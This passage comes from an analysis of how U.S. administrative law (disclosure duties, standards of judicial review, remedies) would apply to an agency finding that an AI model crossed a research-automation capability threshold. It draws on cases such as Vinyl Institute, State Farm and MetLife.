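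The same court applied this to selective disclosure in *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The FCC had issued a rule letting companies provide internet access over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would cause interference. The agency relied on five sets of field tests by its own engineers, but released them only after issuing the rule and with parts blacked out. One visible heading read "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (broadband over power lines). The D.C. Circuit read the hidden parts privately and held that the FCC could decide which parts of a study to believe but couldn't hide the parts that counted against its rule. It ordered the FCC to publish the studies in full and take comments on them.

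This duty covers the studies the agency relies on, not every internal analysis, and a challenger must show that it had "something useful to say" about the missing material. For an AI threshold, Company B could probably meet that test easily. If the agency set the threshold at 20 tasks after testing seven models, Company B would want to know whether a model that completed 14 was as useful to researchers as one that completed 21.

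Then-Judge Kavanaugh agreed to the disclosure only because precedent bound him. He thought *Portland Cement* fits neither the APA's text nor *Vermont Yankee*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop inventing procedures. Section 553's notice requirement doesn't mention data. The majority replied that it was interpreting the statutory right to comment, which means little if people can't see the evidence.

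Kavanaugh has the better reading of section 553 taken alone. But Judge Tatel found another basis for disclosure in section 706, which requires courts to review "the whole record". A court can't do that if the agency has removed the unfavorable pages from studies it cites. The argument also applies to orders, though it only ensures that the court sees the evidence, possibly long after the comment period.

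Brooker suggests that if courts abandon *Portland Cement*, commenters could request the data under the Freedom of Information Act instead. This looks like a poor substitute, since the radio operators made such a request before the FCC issued its rule and got one document. The Act also exempts trade secrets, which would let an agency withhold many AI test logs.

For now, courts still enforce the duty, including outside Washington. In February 2026 the full Fifth Circuit vacated a rule on disclosing airline fees because the Transportation Department had not let the public comment on a critical study. According to 600 Camp's *New Notice Needed* (2025), the study supplied basic assumptions behind the rule's estimated net benefits of $30 million to $254 million a year. A panel had already found the rule defective in January 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).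 Because the department conceded the violation, the case does little to answer Kavanaugh's objection.

### A test order that failed on its record

The most useful precedent for an AI order is *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). In March 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals, on earthworms and birds. An industry group challenged the bird test, which involved feeding the chemical to northern bobwhite quail and observing their reproduction.

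The statute required the EPA to explain why it needed new data, how it had used existing data, and why it needed to test on animals. In its order, the EPA mentioned federal monitoring that had found the chemical in soil and water, and a 1979 study in which researchers injected it into chicken eggs. The agency noted that the study covered only short-term effects. It said little about alternatives to animal testing except that none would work.

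The EPA had done more work than this suggests. Its internal file contained spreadsheets on the studies and computer models it had considered, and an estimate that the bird test would cost $288,283. But the industry group received this part of the file only after it sued. The agency's brief then explained clearly why three computer models couldn't replace the test (one predicted harm to aquatic species, not birds). An EPA official also told the court why toxicologists don't use data on mammals to predict effects on birds.

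The statute required the D.C. Circuit to look for substantial evidence, roughly enough to satisfy a reasonable person, in "the record taken as a whole". Judge Henderson, writing for the court, held that this record could not include non-public material that the EPA had failed to disclose when it issued the order. Without that material, the EPA hadn't adequately explained its use of existing studies, the need for animal testing or the cost. The court vacated the order and sent the matter back to the EPA.

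The agency won on other points. It could choose an order over a rule because an order was faster, though Judge Walker didn't join that part of the opinion. It also didn't have to prove that birds were exposed to harmful amounts before asking for the test.

The companies wanted to add a consultant's report to the record. The order had given them 30 days to submit studies that the EPA might have missed, but they had neither done so nor asked for more time. Henderson treated the proceeding as still open after the order, so the companies had missed their chance to add the report. Such submissions could succeed, since the EPA had canceled a test requirement for another chemical after a company sent it a study.

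An AI agency would take an obvious risk by issuing an order that supports its finding only with "23 of 40; see internal test report". If the agency had withheld the report, a court that followed *Vinyl Institute* would ignore it and have only the number to consider. Company A would also take a risk if it saved its best evidence for the lawsuit.

The decision's reach is uncertain, partly because it interprets a chemical-safety statute whose review standard is stricter than the APA's. Part of its reasoning is also open to question. Henderson relied on the 1943 *Chenery* decision, which bars an agency from defending its action in court with new reasons. That rule covers the explanations in the EPA's brief, but the spreadsheets were evidence the agency apparently already had, and under *Overton Park* they would normally be part of the record. A court applying the ordinary APA to an AI order might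 therefore still consider the internal test report.

The opinion also doesn't discuss confidential data. It sometimes describes the fault as keeping material from the public and sometimes as revealing it only in litigation. If an agency showed its test logs to Company A before the decision but to nobody else, only the second description would favor the agency. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the risk for its emergency orders, because the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order at the hearing.

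### What the file on Company A should hold

No statute lists the contents of a record for a capability determination. The table's entries are inferences from these cases and from the ways the two scores could differ. They describe a sound record, which is more than the law requires for an informal order.

| | Docket for a rule setting the line at 20 | Record of a formal hearing on Company A | File for an informal order to Company A |
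|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Every model tested to choose the line, with dates | Exact version, proved by a witness or agreed by both sides | Exact version, and whether its safeguards were on |
| **Prompts, time and tools** | The proposed conditions, and results under other conditions | The full instructions and logs as exhibits | The same logs, sent to the company before the decision |
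| **Number of runs** | All runs for all models, with the spread of scores | All runs, with testimony on any that the agency discarded | All runs, and a note on why any didn't count |
| **Scoring** | The marking guide, and how often two markers agreed | Each answer and mark, with the markers available for questions | A mark for each task, and the reasons in disputed cases |
| **Company's contrary run** | A comment showing how much the conditions matter | The score of 18, with the company's logs and witnesses | The score of 18 and its logs, with the date they arrived |
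| **Agency's answer** | A reply in the explanation of the final rule | Findings on each important dispute | A written explanation of why the agency relied on 23 |

It matters which version of a model the agency tests. A test of Mythos 5 might provide little evidence of what users could do with Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. A developer can also update a model while the agency is still testing it. Unless someone preserves the tested version, nobody can check the result later. The Kill Switch bill would require a company to keep the model's weights after an emergency order, and an agency would be wise to get a similar commitment before it starts any test.

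Marks for each task can settle a dispute that a total score can't. If 21 of the 23 passes were clear and only two depended on a marker's judgment, Company A would stay above the threshold even if it won the argument over both. If only 19 were clear, the outcome would depend on the other four.

### Trade secrets and test tasks

If the agency publishes all 40 tasks with model answers in a public docket, they may end up in the text that developers use for training. A model that could otherwise complete 16 tasks might then complete 22 because it had memorized the answers to six more, and would cross the threshold without being any better at research.

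The logs may contain Company A's secrets too, such as how its research tools work or how much computing each answer takes. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so the agency couldn't simply put everything online for Company B to read.

*American Radio* limits how much an agency can leave out, but the court noted that the FCC had raised no other confidentiality concern about publishing its studies. An agency with a real need for secrecy would have a better argument for withholding material. It could publish the test conditions, the marking guide, some retired tasks and every score, including the unfavorable ones, while withholding the current tasks. Outside experts bound to secrecy could examine the current tasks and report publicly on whether they measure what the agency says they do. The agency could also publish a digital fingerprint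 of the task set before testing, to prove later that it hadn't changed the tasks to get a result. Whether this would satisfy *Portland Cement* is untested.

If the agency proceeds by order, it can show the tasks and logs to a few of Company A's engineers and lawyers under a confidentiality agreement. In a formal hearing, it can similarly limit access by sealing exhibits and closing sessions. If Company A has never seen the tasks, the agency would also have to let the company run its model on them, perhaps on government computers. Otherwise the company could not produce a score that contradicts the agency's.

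This is easier than protecting a public docket, but it still uses up tasks, because engineers who have seen them could help train the next model. If the agency tested two models a year from each of six developers and retired the whole set each time, it would need 480 new tasks a year, about as hard as the old ones. It would need fewer if it kept the engineers who see the tasks away from training.

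A court could read the sealed material privately, as courts already do with classified evidence, though that practice raises separate problems. But *Vinyl Institute* makes it risky to assume that a sealed file counts as part of the record under every statute. Congress could remove the doubt by defining the record to include confidential material if the company had access to it before the decision and the agency published a summary. Company B would then see only the summary, and might have to accept the score of 23 without checking it when the agency cites it in the next case.

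## How closely a court examines the result

Even with the whole file on Company A, including the sealed logs, a judge still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Section 706 of the APA (text at govinfo) lists six grounds for setting aside agency action, and two of them deal with weak evidence. Courts must set aside any action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". They must also set aside findings "unsupported by substantial evidence", but only where a statute required the agency to base its decision on the record of a hearing.

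A notice-and-comment rule that sets the threshold at 20 tasks would therefore get arbitrary-and-capricious review, and so would an informal order finding that Company A's model scored 23. Findings from formal proceedings get substantial-evidence review, whether they support a rule or an order. (Whether the agency has read its statute correctly is a separate question, which judges have had to answer for themselves since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024.)

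### Whether the two tests differ

The "substantial evidence" standard sounds stricter, and companies often argue that it should apply. In July 1982, after a formal hearing, the Federal Reserve Board approved Citicorp's application to sell data-processing services through a subsidiary. Six weeks later it amended its regulations on such services for all bank holding companies. A trade association of data-processing firms challenged both decisions. Citicorp told the court that the approval had to be supported by substantial evidence, while the regulation only had to avoid being arbitrary.

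Scalia (1984), in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors*, rejected that distinction for the D.C. Circuit, where he was then a judge. Substantial evidence means only enough evidence for a judge to leave the question to a jury, and Scalia found it "impossible to conceive of a 'nonarbitrary' factual judgment" that rested on less. On this view, both tests require the same factual support, but courts look for it in different records. After a formal hearing, the evidence must be in the closed record. After an informal decision, it can be anywhere in the material officials had before them, which may include papers the company never saw.

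Scalia also pointed out that a stricter test for formal orders would perversely have required more proof for the Citicorp approval, which the Board could rethink in the next case, than for a regulation covering the whole country. Likewise, the stricter test would require more proof for a formal order finding that 20 of 40 tasks amounts to automating AI research than for a rule that imposed the same finding on every developer.

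*Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951) may suggest that the substantial-evidence test is tougher than this. A company had fired an employee who testified at a labor hearing. The examiner who heard the witnesses didn't believe that the testimony was the reason, but the National Labor Relations Board did. The labor statute had originally made the Board's findings conclusive if "supported by evidence," and some judges had looked only for evidence on the Board's side (the opinion in Open Casebook's *Review of Fact* covers this history). The Supreme Court told them to consider the evidence against the finding too, including the examiner's contrary view. The appeals court, which had upheld the Board, then ruled for the company.

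But section 706 itself requires courts to consider the whole record under both tests, so the case fits Scalia's argument. The case matters in practice to Company A because normally only a formal proceeding produces an examiner's report. If a hearing officer had watched the engineers testify and believed the score of 18, the agency head would find it harder to defend 23.

In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the appeals court that hears patent cases must review the Patent Office's findings under the APA. The appeals court had instead used the somewhat stricter test that appeals courts apply to trial judges' findings. Justice Breyer wrote that the difference was so fine that the Court could find no other case in which it would have changed the outcome. He was comparing that stricter test with the APA's tests, not the APA's two tests with each other, so the decision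 supports Scalia only indirectly. But if using a stricter test almost never changes the result, choosing between the APA's two tests probably doesn't change it often either.

Some statutes set their own standard of review. Scalia's examples include the workplace-safety, mine-safety and flammable-fabrics laws, which require substantial evidence even for rules made without a trial-type hearing. The Fifth Circuit had read a similar clause in the Consumer Product Safety Act as requiring closer review than usual. Scalia doubted that Congress normally means this, because it would leave judges with an "ineffable" standard somewhere between the ordinary tests. Sponsors of an AI bill who wanted closer review would do better to say so explicitly than to rely on the phrase "substantial evidence". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose the arbitrary-and-capricious test for final emergency orders. Neither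 test applies to export-control letters.

### What makes judges look harder

Since the standards are so similar, the outcome usually depends on what kind of finding the agency made and how well it explained itself.

Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions. After *Vermont Yankee*, the dispute over nuclear waste returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Nobody could prove this, and the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty. The Court upheld the rule, writing that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science rather than simple findings of fact.

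A capability determination contains both predictions and facts. The belief that models completing 20 tasks will make AI research dangerously fast is a prediction, and a court would probably accept it if the agency gave sensible reasons. The number of tasks Company A's model completed in May is closer to a simple fact, though judging a disputed answer takes expertise.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) applied similar deference to the approval of a single project, an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted a 3,600-page environmental report for its inadequate analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about how far to investigate. The case arose under an environmental statute that requires agencies to study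 effects but not to avoid them, so a court might defer less to an order that takes a product off the market. Still, the Court deferred to the agency on both the rule in *Baltimore Gas* and the order in *Seven County*, which suggests that deference on technical questions doesn't depend on the legal form.

Courts soon stop deferring to an agency that ignores a serious objection. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had repealed a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected drivers to detach the belts. That might have justified dropping the belts, but the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court has since cited the case for the principle that an agency must consider every important aspect of a problem.

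*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) made this more demanding. The EPA had written one plan for 23 states whose air pollution drifted into neighboring states. Court orders then took 12 of the states out of the plan, at least temporarily. Commenters had warned that the plan's emission limits might not make sense for a smaller group of states, and the EPA had answered mainly that the plan could continue without some of the states. Five justices suspended the plan because they thought the EPA probably hadn't explained why the same limits still made sense. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that commenters had barely raised this objection, and that the EPA's method for choosing the limits didn't seem to depend on how many states took part.

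An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it set the threshold at 20 after testing seven models, and commenters showed that three of them had been trained on the tasks. The agency would have to explain why the other four results still supported 20, not just state that the rule could survive without the three.

A rule attracts more objections than an order, and the agency may have to find the serious ones among thousands of comments. An order usually has one opponent, but that opponent knows the model better than anyone and has a strong incentive to develop one good objection thoroughly. It is hard to say in general which situation is more dangerous for the agency.

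An agency can also lose in court for not following its own standard. The leading case about an order is *Allentown Mack Sales & Service, Inc. v. NLRB* (1998). The new owners of a truck dealership had polled employees about whether they still wanted a union. The Labor Board allowed such polls if the employer had a "good faith reasonable doubt" that the union had majority support. It found that these owners had none, although several workers had told them of dissatisfaction with the union. The Supreme Court accepted the Board's standard as rational but held that the evidence didn't support the finding. The Court thought the Board might in practice be demanding much more than reasonable doubt, and required it to apply the test it had announced. By analogy, an agency whose published threshold is 20 tasks couldn't treat 18 as enough.

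An agency may change its standard. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

### The greenhouse-gas endangerment finding

The EPA's 2009 finding on greenhouse gases is probably the best-known general finding that something is dangerous enough to regulate. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles if it judges that they add to pollution that can reasonably be expected to endanger people's health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court ordered the agency to decide whether greenhouse gases met this description or explain why it couldn't. The agency concluded that six gases together endanger the public and that vehicle emissions contribute to the danger. It set limits for cars and light trucks in 2010.

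Several states and industry groups sued, arguing that the EPA should have considered what regulation would cost, whether it would work, and how well people could adapt to a warmer climate. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* (2012), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The court said the statute required the EPA to decide only whether the pollution endangers people and whether vehicles contribute to it, and that both questions called for scientific judgment. The agency could consider costs later, when it set the limits.

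The challengers also complained that the EPA had handed its judgment to others by relying heavily on large reviews of the research by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The D.C. Circuit called this "little more than a semantic trick". The EPA had checked how those bodies worked and what they concluded, and it was "not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question. An AI agency could probably rely on independent evaluators' reports in the same way if it examined their methods and reached its own conclusion.

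The court also accepted the EPA's finding even though it was based on judgment and specified no level of warming at which the danger began. So an agency with a similarly worded statute might be able to find, without choosing between 17, 20 and 25 tasks, that models able to automate AI research endanger the public. It would need a number later, when it had to say which developers were covered.

In 2014 the Supreme Court reversed part of the 2012 decision, but on other grounds, as National Law Review's *Significant Step Towards Deregulation* notes. The finding survived until the EPA rescinded it, along with all greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles, in a rule published on 18 February 2026. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency reasoned that the Act covers only pollution with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too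 small to matter, and that limiting them would be costly and futile. The agency had also proposed to argue that climate science was too uncertain, but dropped this from the final rule. The Harvard program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the rescission still depends on a scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are insignificant.

On 5 October 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rescission while lawsuits against it continue, according to Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The challengers say the EPA should reopen the matter because it relied on computer modeling that the public had no chance to comment on. They also say the agency's record is incomplete and should include the version of its answers to comments that existed when it announced the decision. The judges left that dispute to the panel that will decide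 the case. The rescission did not cover separate findings about other sources, and the one for power plants was still in place in August, according to *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026).

A later administration can thus rescind a general finding that courts have upheld. The EPA has also given up much of the deference that courts show to technical judgments, because it relied mainly on its reading of the Act, and judges now decide such legal questions for themselves. If they agree with the agency's narrowest reading, a future EPA couldn't restore the finding by collecting better evidence.

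### MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, place a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if it finds that the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. This is similar to a capability determination because officials predict how one company could affect everyone else, and their finding triggers legal duties.

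In July 2013, the council told MetLife, a large insurer, that it was considering designating the company. MetLife's representatives met the staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. After a hearing in November 2014, the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages. By most of the procedural measures in the earlier sections, MetLife did far better than Anthropic did in June 2026.

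In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), a federal trial court rescinded the Council's designation of MetLife, even though the Dodd-Frank Act limited the court to asking whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The judge called that test narrow and highly deferential, but "not toothless".

The council's own guidance caused most of the trouble. In 2012, after two rounds of public comment, it said it would look at six categories of evidence, three of them to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, it used all six only to assess what would happen if the company got into distress. It might have been able to justify this change, but it insisted in its decision, in its briefs and at oral argument that nothing had changed. Collyer found that it had, and held that an agency can't explain a change it refuses to admit.

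The guidance also described a threat to stability as one severe enough to do "significant damage on the broader economy". The council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, and said the holders "could sustain losses". It refused to subtract $48.7 billion of exposures backed by collateral, and it never estimated the size of the losses or identified which firms would suffer them. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

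The last ground was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, partly because the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written the standards that would apply to insurers. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA couldn't ignore cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". Dodd-Frank tells the council to consider other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. The council never answered MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more likely to fail.

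This is the weakest part of the decision. A clause about factors that the council "deems appropriate" leaves the choice largely to the council, and "risk-related" is narrower than the language in *Michigan*. The finding about the guidance is much stronger, and Collyer said it was enough by itself.

The government appealed, but after a change of administration the two sides agreed to end the appeal in January 2018, so no appeals court ruled on any of this. In 2019 the council issued new guidance under which it would deal first with risky activities across an industry and designate individual companies only if that failed. Before designating a company, it would also estimate how likely the company was to get into distress and compare the costs and benefits. In 2023, under another administration, it dropped all of these commitments. This time it announced and explained the changes, which it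 had failed to do with MetLife.

An AI agency should be careful about what it promises in its guidance. Suppose it publishes guidance saying that it will consider a developer's safeguards before restricting a model, then acts against Company A based on the score of 23 alone. Company A could cite *MetLife* to challenge the action even if no statute required the agency to consider safeguards. Vaguer guidance would have been safer for the agency but less useful to developers.

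These two cases don't show that courts are gentler with rules. Both courts applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The wording of the EPA's statute let it ignore cost, whereas Collyer read the council's statute to require considering cost. The EPA didn't need to quantify the danger, but the council had bound itself to show severe damage and then hadn't tried to. In other cases, the rules in *State Farm* and *Ohio* failed, while the orders in *Seven County* and *China Telecom* survived.

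### A score of 23 against a score of 18

A court reviewing the order against Company A would ask whether a reasonable official could have found that the model had crossed the threshold of 20, without deciding whether the right score was 23 or 18.

Suppose both sides ran the test under the same conditions and nobody knows anything else about the model. The two scores average 20.5. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard deviation of a two-run average is about 2.2 tasks (3.2 divided by the square root of 2), so the chance that the model's true average is at least 20 is roughly 59 percent. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a court would probably have to accept either finding, under either standard, if the official had explained it properly.

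The explanation is where Company A has a chance. Here is how some likely disputes would probably come out, by analogy with the cases on other subjects:

| What the agency did | Informal order, arbitrary-and-capricious review | Formal order, substantial-evidence review |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on 23 and never mentioned the 18 that Company A had submitted | Probably set aside | Probably set aside |
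| Explained why its own time limits and tools were more realistic | Probably upheld | Probably upheld |
| Relied on a second run of 24 that was in its files but that Company A never saw | The second run may count, unless due process or a statute like the one in *Vinyl Institute* excludes it | The second run doesn't count |
| Rejected a hearing officer's finding that the right score was 18 | Usually doesn't arise | Possibly upheld, but the officer's finding counts against the agency |
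| Used one run after promising developers an average of three | Probably set aside unless it explained the change | Probably set aside unless it explained the change |

The results differ only in the third and fourth rows, and in both the difference comes from the record.

The same two scores would matter much less in a challenge to a rule. Company A might argue that its score of 18 shows how sensitive the test is to the choice of tools. If it had made this point in its comments, the agency would have to answer it, but a court would be unlikely to reject the line of 20 just because 22 or 25 would also have been reasonable. Company A also couldn't easily get a ruling on its own score from this lawsuit, because the rule leaves that question for later.

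If a rule fixes the test and an order applies it, the order is easier for a court to review. The court can check whether the agency used the tools and time limits in the rule, counted correctly, and considered any request for a waiver. The case against an agency would be clearer if it had broken its own rule than if it had made a debatable scientific choice.

### Who is free of the duties afterward

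When a court sets aside a rule, it usually does so for everyone. If Company A persuaded a judge that the agency had ignored a serious objection to the threshold, Company B would be free of the duties too, even if it had supported the rule. If the agency had instead issued a separate order to each company, Company B's order would remain in force after the court set aside Company A's. MetLife's victory did not directly free AIG and Prudential, two other insurers on the council's list, which stayed under Federal Reserve supervision until the council removed them in 2017 and 2018.

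A court that sets aside a rule usually does so for everyone, but its power to do that is not entirely settled. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting people who aren't parties to a case. It expressly left open whether the APA lets them set aside an agency's action for everyone, and lower courts have continued to do so. In May 2026 a federal trial judge set aside wildlife-protection documents that covered surface mining in 24 states, and in August the court refused to suspend that ruling during the appeal, according to LAW.co's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Office of Surface Mining* (2026).

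A court can also send a rule back for correction while leaving it in force. The D.C. Circuit considers how serious the mistake was and how much disruption setting the rule aside would cause. Sometimes challengers who win would rather keep the defective decision for a while. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a case in which the D.C. Circuit delayed its judgment for 12 months because setting the agencies' plan aside would have harmed the challengers by restoring what came before it. The same could happen if an AI agency tightened a threshold from 25 tasks to 20 and a safety group sued because it wanted 15. If the group won and the court simply removed the new rule, the threshold would return to 25.

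A rule can be challenged in court for longer than an order can. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and later sued over a 2011 Federal Reserve regulation on the debit card fees that merchants pay. The normal deadline for suing the government is six years, and the government argued that this deadline had passed in 2017. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the regulation first injures the company that is suing. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a threshold adopted in 2027 and, if it won, might free every developer from it. Congress can prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from the rule's publication, as it has for many agencies.

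Even a short deadline for challenging an agency's legal interpretation may not stop a later court from re-examining it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice had sued a company over unwanted faxed advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission then interpreted the law on such faxes as not covering those received through online services. Under a separate statute, challenges to the Commission's interpretation had to be filed in an appeals court within 60 days, so the trial judge treated the interpretation as binding. The Supreme Court held that it wasn't, because a trial court in an enforcement case must normally decide for itself what the law means unless Congress has clearly ruled this out.

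So if an AI agency sued Company B for ignoring the threshold, Company B might still be able to argue that completing 20 tasks isn't what Congress meant by automating AI research. *McLaughlin* was about a legal interpretation, so it is less clear whether Company B could also dispute the science behind the 20-task threshold. Congress could bar both arguments by saying that a rule that could have been challenged when it was issued can't be challenged in an enforcement case, as it has for many rules under the Clean Air Act.

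The Commission had issued its interpretation as an order, so an agency can't avoid *McLaughlin* just by announcing a general policy in an individual case. An order that decides only whether Company A is covered is less vulnerable to late challenges, because Company A normally has to challenge it within a fixed time, which would be 60 days under the Kill Switch bill, and nobody else has much reason to. But if the agency later cites that order against Company B, Company B can contest the line of 20 in its own case, because it had no chance to do so in Company A's.
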